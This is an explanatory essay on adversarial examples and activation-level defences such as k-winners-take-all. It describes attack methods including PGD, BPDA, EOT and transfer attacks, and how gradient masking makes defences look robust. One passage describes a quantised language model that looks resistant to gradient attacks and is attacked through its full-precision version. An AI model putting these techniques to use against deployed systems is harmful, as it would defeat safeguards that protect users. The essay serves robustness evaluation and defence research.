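# Do activation-level constraints give real guarantees or only the appearance of them?

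## What an activation constraint is and what it could guarantee

An activation constraint is a rule that limits the internal values a neural network can take on. Engineers either build the rule into the network's architecture or apply it while the network runs. One simple rule keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Researchers have proposed such rules to make networks harder to fool, easier to interpret, and easier to steer. Each rule ensures that some property holds on every input, but that property may not guarantee anything a user cares about.

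### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions. An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

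The replacement step is ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common activation function. Each entry of h is the activation of one unit in the layer, meaning the value that unit takes on a given input. ReLU is already a mild activation constraint, since it makes negative activations impossible. This isn't considered a safety property, and a stronger constraint may not be one either.

The last layer produces one score z for each possible label, and the highest score decides the answer. To train the network, engineers need a number for how wrong it is on an image x whose correct label is y. This number is the loss, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy:

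L(x, y) = −z_y + log(Σ_j e^(z_j))

The loss is near zero when the correct label's score is much higher than the others, and it grows as that lead shrinks. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. We can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel were made slightly brighter. An attacker can use this gradient to choose pixel changes that raise the loss and push the network toward an error.

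### Adversarial examples and the people who make them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, in a way that should not change the right answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made them for every network they studied. When random noise made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced that to 0%, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

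*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of why. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the sum by ε·m·n. This increase grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.03 the sum increases by more than 9.

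That ε is the perturbation budget, the most an attacker may change any single value. Digital images usually store brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, and the customary budget for small photographs has long been 8/255, or about 0.031. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new activation-level defence, still uses that budget.

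The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one it may be impossible to prove the defence wrong by experiment. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and knows how the defence works. In a black-box model, the attacker has less, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same two categories in its taxonomy of attacks (2025). Serious evaluations assume a white box, following an old principle from cryptography that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret.

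(A per-pixel budget is a crude picture of a real attacker, who might just as well rotate the image. Carlini and colleagues concede this. Their defence of it is that a network which fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail against somebody with a freer hand.)

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker in fact climbs the loss. Starting from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats one update:

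xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The sign term moves each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε.

Attackers who can't compute the target's gradients can instead use a transfer attack, in which they run PGD on their own network and submit the result to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial examples carry over between networks with different numbers of layers and, less reliably, between networks trained on entirely different images.

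### Robust accuracy depends on who is attacking

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two levels:

min over weights θ of the average, over images, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

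The inner maximum is the attacker's job and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. They then measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. Their test set was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the budget was 8/255. These are the results for one network:

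| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| 7-step PGD, white-box | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD, white-box | 45.8% |

Every row of the table tests the same weights. Someone who had tried only the weakest transfer attack could have reported a robust accuracy of 86% without any arithmetic error. The true figure is the share of images that no allowed change can make the model misclassify, so each attack gives only an upper bound on it. The table shows only that the true figure is at most 45.8%.

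Upper bounds on robust accuracy can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. They tested 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop of the kind a better attack can produce even when the original estimate was honest. One defence on handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero.

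AutoAttack has since become the usual yardstick, but it also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) used it for a public leaderboard and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, in case AutoAttack had overestimated a model's robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models for changes of up to 8/255. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and even the best model reaches only 75.28%. That model scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

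### Three kinds of assurance

A guarantee about a network with an activation constraint can mean any of three things, which are easiest to tell apart with the quantifiers written out. Let h(x) be the activations of the constrained layer on input x, and f(x) the label the network gives x.

A structural guarantee is a property of the activations that holds on every input by construction:

for all x: h(x) has at most k non-zero entries

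A behavioural guarantee is a proved statement about the output. For a particular image x with correct label y, it could be:

for all δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε: f(x + δ) = y

A proof of this kind for a single prediction is called a certificate. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only a specific list of images and guarantee nothing about any others.

An empirical estimate rests on attacks that failed:

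f(x + δ*) = y, for the one δ* that this attack produced

Neither the structural statement nor the behavioural one implies the other without further argument, because f does not appear in "at most k non-zero entries" and h does not appear in the definition of robustness. Both statements begin with "for all", which may be why they are so easy to confuse.

The behavioural guarantee and the empirical estimate both concern f, but the guarantee covers every change in a set, while the estimate covers only the single change that a search returned. An attacker can refute "for all δ" with one counterexample, whereas a defender has to rule out all of them to establish it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains this asymmetry. Even a large number of random trials is unlikely to find the rare failures that an attacker looks for. Carlini and colleagues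 calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk is the average, over images, of the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set. The measured risk is the average loss at the points one attack returned. Those points belong to the set, so the measured risk can never exceed the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A low measured risk alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is robust or just obscure to the attack.

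A proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, and an attack can give an upper bound. One of the handwritten-digit models that Croce and Hein tested came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. For most defended networks, nobody knows the robust accuracy nearly as precisely.

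### Exactly two active units, and a label that flips

A toy network small enough to check by hand shows that the three kinds of assurance need not hold together. The image has two pixels with brightness a and b, each between 0 and 1. The layer has three units, whose raw values are 1 + a, 1 + b and 3. It keeps the two largest values and sets the other to zero, and if a = b it keeps the first unit rather than the second. The layer therefore always keeps the third unit, along with whichever of the other two is larger. Every raw value is at least 1, so exactly two activations are non-zero on every possible image.

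("Exactly" takes some care. The k-winners-take-all function, or k-WTA, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define it, keeps the k largest values of a layer. That gives "at most k non-zero" once there is a rule for ties. "Exactly k" also requires that the survivors are never zero themselves.)

The output score is the first activation minus the second, and the third doesn't affect it. A score of zero or more means label A, and a negative score means label B.

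We assume that A is the right label for the image a = 0.53, b = 0.48 and for every image within the 8/255 budget. The image's activations are 1.53, 0 and 3, so its score is 1.53 and its label is A. Darkening the first pixel by 0.03 and brightening the second by 0.03 stays within the budget and changes the raw values to 1.50, 1.51 and 3. The activations become 0, 1.51 and 3, so the score is −1.51 and the label is B. Two units are active both before and after the change.

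The rule does not cause the flip in this example. Without the rule, the score is a − b, and the network gives label A exactly when a is at least b. With the rule, it gives label A under the same condition. The two networks therefore label every image identically and are equally easy to fool, so the structural guarantee adds no robustness.

A behavioural guarantee is still possible. An attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, and so can shift the difference a − b by at most 16/255, about 0.063. Any image whose two pixels differ by more than that keeps its label under every allowed change. This proof is complete and doesn't depend on the number of active units.

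The rule can distort the empirical estimate. Suppose we run PGD on both networks from the image above. Without the rule, PGD follows the gradient to darken the first pixel and brighten the second, and the label flips. With the rule, the second unit is at zero, so the score is 1 + a and its gradient with respect to b is zero. PGD darkens the first pixel to 0.499 but never changes the second, and the label stays at A. An evaluator would record the image as robust only for the network with the rule, although both networks give the same label to every image. This is a small example of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although successful changes exist. Random starting points would make the attack succeed about one time in five.

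### The missing premise

Drawing a useful conclusion from a fact about activations requires a further premise. For every proposed constraint, we should ask what that premise is and whether anyone has shown it to be true.

A robustness guarantee needs a premise about how fast the output can change. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues sketched a version that bounds how much each layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, then multiplies the bounds together. A small enough product proves that no adversarial example exists nearby. A large product doesn't show whether one exists. The toy network with its rule has no such bound, because its score jumps by at least 2 when b overtakes a, however small the change in input.

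Readability assumes that each active unit stands for something a person could name. Szegedy and colleagues also questioned this assumption. They compared the images that most activated a single unit with those that most activated a random mixture of units, and found the two sets equally coherent. If networks spread their features over overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, then even a short list of active units may be hard to interpret.

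Adjusting an internal value controls the output only if the output depends on that value in the way the person adjusting it expects. Somebody could name the toy network's third unit "danger" and set it to zero on every image, and no label would change.

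## Gradient masking and how it differs from robustness

In the toy network, the rule kept PGD from finding a successful attack that still existed. The same thing happens in full-sized defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) ranks it among the most common reasons a defence appears to work and later breaks.

An exact definition can start from the true and measured risk of Uesato and colleagues, which for a single image x with correct label y are:

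M(x) = max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y)

A(x) = L(x + δ*, y), for the δ* that the attack found

Robustness depends on M(x) alone. If M(x) is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so the label can't flip. Gradient masking occurs when A(x) falls far short of M(x) because the gradients are missing or misleading. An attack can also fall short because somebody stopped it after one step, which isn't gradient masking, but the term "obscurity" used by Uesato and colleagues covers both cases.

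### A staircase with no slope

Suppose the loss depends on a single input x between 0 and 1 and equals floor(10x)/10, where floor rounds down to a whole number. Its graph is a staircase with steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high. The slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, which is zero at x = 0.42, so PGD started there stays there. With a budget of 0.5, the loss it finds, A, is 0.4, although the loss at x = 0.92, which is within the budget, is 0.9.

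An attacker can recover the slope without calculus, by evaluating the loss at two points and dividing the difference by the distance between them:

| Distance moved from x = 0.42 | Loss there | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

The staircase never lies more than 0.1 below the straight line x, so an estimate over a distance h is always within 0.1/h of 1. Short distances are useless. They usually give zero, and when they happen to straddle an edge they give something absurd: moving from 0.495 to 0.505 gives a slope of 10. (On a small colour photograph, this method takes at least 3,072 extra evaluations per gradient, one for each pixel value. That is slow, but an attacker can afford it.)

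Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used a finer staircase to show how masking misleads CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from the size of the gradient at many random points. The staircase is ceil(cx)/c with c = 255, where ceil rounds up. An image stored in steps of 1/255 passes through it unchanged, so putting the staircase in front of a network doesn't change the network's predictions on stored images. But it makes every sampled gradient zero, so even a very fragile network gets a high CLEVER score. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that random sampling is likely to escape small regions of masked gradients, but accepted that automatic differentiation can't handle a staircase.

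### How the term arose

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored image and therefore has no gradient to follow. They got round such defences with a transfer attack, in which they trained an ordinary network on the labels the target gave to their inputs, then used adversarial examples made against that substitute to attack the target.

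They tried this on defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks the gradients close to the training images. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the defended digit classifier, but it succeeded through the substitute at every setting of the defence they tested. Adversarial training with a small budget had a similar weakness. A network trained on changes of 0.15 misclassified 10% of the images when they attacked it directly at 0.3, and 39% when the attack came from the substitute. For a network trained on changes of 0.3, the figures were 0.9% and 1.3%, so its resistance to the direct attack was more than an effect of local gradients.

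Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training can produce masking on its own. Engineers had been using single-step attacks for adversarial training on large images, because PGD was too expensive. That makes A(x) the training target in place of M(x), and there are two quite different ways to make A(x) small:

robust network: A(x) ≈ M(x) ≈ 0

degenerate network: A(x) ≪ M(x)

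The training objective contains only A(x), so it can't distinguish between them. An Inception v3 image classifier trained this way was close to the degenerate case. A single-step attack using its own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, while changes computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. Its gradients were larger than those of the ordinary version of the same network, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10, but the loss curved so sharply near each image that they pointed in directions unhelpful to the attack.

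In 2018, Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, such as the use of a non-differentiable layer. The Inception network's gradients are masked but not obfuscated, since nothing in its architecture makes them misleading.

### Broken gradients and their repairs

Athalye and colleagues found that designs obfuscate gradients in three ways, and they matched each with a method of attack.

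**Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, because the network contains a jump, a rounding step or an unstable calculation. The remedy is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. Suppose a layer s is a staircase and f is the rest of the network. For a single input, the chain rule gives

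∇ₓ f(s(x)) = s′(x) · f′(s(x))

and s′(x) is zero. BPDA keeps s in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth function g ≈ s in the backward pass:

∇ₓ f(s(x)) ≈ g′(x) · f′(s(x))

For the staircase above, we can use g(x) = x, so g′(x) = 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. Replacing s with g in both the forward and backward passes is simpler, but Athalye and colleagues found that it worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another.

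Thermometer encoding looked robust because it masked gradients. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps in the backward pass, and their attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone does better than 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

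**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they run, as stochastic activation pruning does when it switches off units at random. A gradient from one run describes only that run's choices. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many. If t is a random transformation of the input, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to tₙ are separate random draws. One defence resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. EOT left none, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

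**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies anything, for example to "clean" the image. The chain rule then multiplies so many factors together that the product shrinks to nothing or blows up. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. If g is the cleaning step, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

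The defended network's output is then f(h(z)), and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients. This attack works perfectly only if the cleaning step does. Defense-GAN cleans each digit by replacing it with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images within the generator's range that fooled the classifier. A perfect cleaning step would have left these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search for the nearest image was imperfect and altered them. The attackers used BPDA instead and succeeded on 45% of images.

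Athalye and colleagues developed these methods in a survey of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. By their count, Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. They couldn't reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, Mądry's adversarial training and a close relative of it.

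### Gradients that fail by accident

A simple mechanism can mask gradients. In their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues imagine adding a layer to an undefended network that rounds the final scores extremely finely. The rounding can change a label only when two scores are almost tied, so M(x) hardly changes, but every gradient becomes zero or undefined. By the definition above, the network has strong masking and no added robustness, and an attacker needs only finite differences to attack it.

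An even odder case is a layer that computes log(exp(y)), which equals y. In exact arithmetic its slope is exp(y)/exp(y) = 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−110) rounds to zero, so at y = −110 the slope becomes 0/0. Tramèr and colleagues found a calculation of this kind, which nobody had added to stop attackers, in a published defence that combined several networks through an error-correcting code. The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% under perturbations of up to 0.031. Accuracy fell below 20% after they removed the unstable operations and changed the loss, and below 5% under repeated attacks aimed at each wrong label.

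In the ballot-reading networks of Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, there was no defence at all. The networks look at a small scan of a bubble on a ballot paper and decide whether a voter has marked it. (They are standard research models, not copies of any vendor's machine.) The task is so easy that the networks become extremely confident, and for one marked bubble a ResNet-20 gave these scores:

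z = (49.218, −48.582)

To turn scores into probabilities, the network exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The exponentials are about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². Adding the small one to the large one changes nothing at 32-bit precision, so the first probability is exactly 1. The second should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest normal 32-bit number, and the computer returned 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the probabilities minus the correct answer:

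(1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0)

The chain rule multiplies everything further back by this zero, so the gradient at the input is also zero. A similar-looking bubble with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 had a second probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient can work as well as a large one, but an exact zero stops the attack.

The attack can avoid this problem by targeting the difference between the two scores directly, which skips the exponentials. Mahmood and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks, on images it had classified correctly. With the cross-entropy loss, the measured robust accuracy was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. With the difference of scores, the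 measured robust accuracy was 0% at both budgets.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) studied masking in networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data rather than to resist attacks. Mahmood and colleagues later saw masking in networks without a defence and believed they were the first to do so.

### Masked and partly robust

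Another of the ballot networks puts more strain on the definition. This ResNet-20 had trained only on clearly empty and clearly filled bubbles. Its gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles in one test, and PGD-style attacks with the cross-entropy loss never changed a label at any budget. These are the results with both losses:

| Budget | Cross-entropy loss | Difference of scores |
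|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

At 64/255, the zero gradients were hiding successful attacks on half the images. At 8/255, as far as anyone has shown, there was nothing to hide. The gradients are equally useless in both rows, so "does this network mask its gradients?" has no single answer under the stricter definition. It depends on the image and the budget. (This network's robustness isn't much use for elections, since its accuracy fell below 80% once the test included ambiguous marks.)

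*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes a metric for comparing it across networks. This approach seems right. Useless gradients make a failed gradient attack uninformative, but they aren't evidence that the network is fragile.

### The argument from failed attacks

Evaluations that masking misleads rest on an argument that people seldom write out:

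1. If an allowed change flips the label, the loss is high at that point.
2. If such a point exists, following the gradient from x leads to one.
3. The attack followed the gradient and flipped no label.
4. Therefore no allowed change flips the label.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 holds for the network's own cross-entropy loss, because when the network misclassifies an input, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2. It can fail for other losses. Tramèr and colleagues found several evaluations whose attack loss tracked misclassification so poorly that even a perfect optimiser might have missed adversarial examples. Premise 3 is a claim about one run of one program, and bugs can make it false.

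Gradient masking makes premise 2 false. A gradient describes the loss in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x, and premise 2 extends that description to the whole budget. No theorem supports this for neural networks in general. It holds fairly well for ordinary networks because their loss changes fairly smoothly over such distances, which is why PGD became the standard attack. A constraint that adds jumps or flat stretches to the activations can make premise 2 false while leaving every adversarial example in place. An evaluator who uses PGD is then relying on a premise that no longer holds.

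### Recent evaluations

Researchers have known all this since 2018, and masking still catches them out. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a separate prediction from each of several inner layers, and combines them with a sorting rule called CrossMax. It had an unusually good argument that its gradients worked. When its inventors started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", the result had cat-like features. Zhang and colleagues attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, adding one technique at a time:

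| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Once the attack used PGD, removing CrossMax while computing it caused the largest further drop, 21.4 points. None of these techniques was new. The cat-like pictures were genuine, but they showed only that gradients worked over very large changes, whereas the robustness claim concerned small ones. One of the defence's inventors discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the attack allowed changes up to ten times the budget.

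*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. With one compression model, Hyperprior, accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection was 78.73% on unaltered images and 78.72% under ten-step white-box PGD at 8/255. BPDA, using a second network trained to imitate the compression, reduced accuracy to 0.02%. PGD did about as well when Hyperprior's gradients were replaced with random noise, so the real gradients had given the attack roughly no help.

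Their main claim is about a different model, CRDR, which restores images with realistic invented detail. They argue that this realism, rather than masking, makes CRDR hard to attack. The evidence is mixed. At 4/255, 400 steps of PGD left 19.22% accuracy with high realism and 7.68% with low realism, so realism does seem to make attacks harder. But most of their adaptive attacks ran for only ten steps. At 8/255, the high-realism version's accuracy was 24.36% after ten steps, 8.86% after 100 and 6.46% after 400. The ten-step figure greatly overstated the robustness, whether because of masking, an unfinished search or both.

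Engineers now routinely round a language model's numbers heavily to fit it on a phone, for reasons unrelated to security. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this turns the model into a step function with zero gradients almost everywhere, which makes it look resistant to simple gradient attacks. An attacker can compute the attack on the full-precision version and transfer it to the rounded one. The paper also suggests EOT, which averages gradients over random transformations, but on its own this can't recover a useful gradient from a rounded model, since the average of many zero gradients is still zero. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem and finds no single testing procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

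Newer papers at least tend to address gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which attacks an object detector called EMS-YOLO, argues that masking doesn't explain its results, since white-box attacks had strong effects and transferred attacks had almost none. This is some evidence that the gradients carry information, but transferred attacks often fail for unrelated reasons. CRDR would pass the same test. At 8/255, an attack computed on the classifier alone left CRDR with 57.36% accuracy, and ten-step white-box PGD left it with 23.92%. Yet Räber and colleagues measured a loss surface almost six times as rough as that of the classifier alone.

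## The k-winners-take-all defence and the argument for it

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a network that deliberately masks its gradients, which many defences do by accident. They replaced ReLU with the k-WTA function and changed nothing else in the network. A revised version, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), appeared at ICLR. Tramèr and colleagues soon reduced the defence's accuracy to about zero, but the original argument is worth reading closely because most of its steps are sound.

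Several earlier papers had argued that any classifier with high accuracy will have adversarial examples, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". The examples would still exist, but an attacker who followed the gradient wouldn't find them. Earlier defences had used rounding or random choices to hide the gradient, but Athalye and colleagues had shown how to approximate it. The gradient of a k-WTA network was supposed to be undefined, which would leave an attacker nothing to approximate.

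Making adversarial examples harder to find lowers A(x), the loss an attack finds, but not M(x), the worst possible loss. That could still be useful in practice if every attacker had to search the same way.

### What k-WTA computes

Winner-take-all networks go back to the 1980s, when Stephen Grossberg described equations for a neural circuit that could pick out the largest of N numbers. Later versions picked out the k largest, but their outputs were only yes or no. The k-WTA function keeps the winning values themselves. For a layer with raw values y₁ to y_N:

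φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

If two units tie for the last place, the one with the smaller index wins. Layers differ greatly in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio γ for the whole network and give each layer

k = ⌊γN⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 65,536 units keeps 6,553 of them. An image network usually arranges its units in a stack of grids called channels. Ranking all the channels together worked better than ranking each one separately.

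A small example shows what happens when the winners change. Suppose a layer has five units and γ = 0.4, so k = 2. The raw values are 2.000, 1.001, 1.000, 0.300 and −0.500, and a unit in the next layer gives them weights of 0.5, 3, −2, 1 and 1. The first two units win. If the third value rises by 0.002, it overtakes the second:

before: 0.5 × 2.000 + 3 × 1.001 = 4.003

after: 0.5 × 2.000 − 2 × 1.002 = −1.004

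With ReLU in place of k-WTA, the same change would have moved the result from 2.303 to 2.299.

In general, when unit j replaces unit i among the winners, the next layer's input jumps by

(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) · x*

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights on the two units and x* is the value they share at the moment of the swap. In the example, this is (−2 − 3) × 1.001, or about −5. The size of the change that triggered the swap doesn't appear in the formula. Had the two values started a millionth apart, a change of two millionths would have caused the same jump. So, as in the toy network, there is no limit to how much the output can change per unit of input.

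"Undefined gradient" is a slightly misleading description of this. As long as the winners stay the same, a k-WTA network is an ordinary linear function with a perfectly good gradient. The gradient is undefined only exactly at a swap, and a computer will almost never land on one. PGD's real difficulty is that each gradient is valid only until the next swap. The gradient again ignores the losing units, so before the swap nothing in it indicates that raising the third value by 0.002 would lower the result by 5. (A ReLU network consists of linear pieces too, but its pieces meet at the edges.)

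### Theorem 1: how often the winners change

Jumps hinder an attacker only if they are close together. Theorem 1 is about their spacing in a single layer with m inputs and l units, where the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and the biases are zero. A layer is roughly in this state before training.

Multiplying an image by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of the units, so only changes of direction matter. Any altered image that points less than 90 degrees away from the original image x can be written as c(x + Δ), where c is a positive number and Δ is perpendicular to x. The theorem applies to all changes with |Δ|²/|x|² of at least β. If

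l ≥ C · (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

for a large enough constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, every one of those changes gives a different set of winners. (The formal version first sets aside an event with a probability of at most 1%, in which some unit has unusually large weights.)

An image has the same winners as x only if every winning unit still has a higher activation than every losing unit. Each of these comparisons cuts the space of images in half along a flat boundary. A layer with 1,000 units and 100 winners makes 90,000 comparisons, and the images that satisfy all of them form a narrow cone around x. Widening the layer adds comparisons and narrows the cone.

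However, the theorem requires extremely wide layers. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values whose root mean square is 0.5, changing every value by the full budget of 8/255 gives a β of about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires about 124 million units, even if C is only 1. The widest layers of a standard ResNet-18 for such photographs have 65,536 units. The weights in those layers are also trained and repeated across the image, whereas the theorem assumes they are random and independent.

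The theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so jumps could still be common in real networks, but only measurement can show whether they are. Xiao and colleagues computed the loss at 2,500 points on a grid around a test image. The loss surface was jagged for trained k-WTA networks and smooth for ReLU networks. They also plotted a k-WTA network's scores under PGD attacks of increasing size and saw frequent jumps.

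Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the set of winners, and a new set may or may not produce a new label. A similar result holds for ReLU networks, whose linear pieces become finer as the layers widen, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike ReLU networks, k-WTA networks jump between pieces, but Theorem 1 doesn't give the size of the jump.

### Theorem 2: why the network can still learn

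Training still works with k-winners-take-all, even though it follows the gradient with respect to the weights, and the winners depend on the weights as well as on the image. Theorem 2 is meant to explain why a function designed to defeat attackers doesn't defeat training too. It considers a fixed k and a finite set of training images, no two of which point in the same direction. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two of the images share any winners. Training could then adjust the output for one image without disturbing the others.

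Xiao and colleagues also prove, as a corollary, that some choice of output weights gives every training image exactly its target value. They pick one winning unit t for each image xᵢ, give that unit an output weight of zᵢ/(Wₜxᵢ), where zᵢ is the target, and set all other output weights to zero. The construction works equally well for random targets, so it shows that the network can memorise its training data but not that it will do well on new images.

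Theorem 2 assumes that k stays fixed as the layer grows, so γ shrinks towards zero, but the experiments use γ = 0.1 or 0.2. At γ = 0.1, each image's winners make up a tenth of the layer, so at most ten of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can have entirely separate winners.

Xiao and colleagues concede that in practice the sets of winners overlap, and describe them as weakly correlated. Their less formal argument is more convincing. The training loss is a sum over many images, and a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps nearly disappear in the sum. Their plots of the loss against the weights during training were largely smooth. An attacker who runs PGD uses the loss on a single image, so the jumps are not averaged out.

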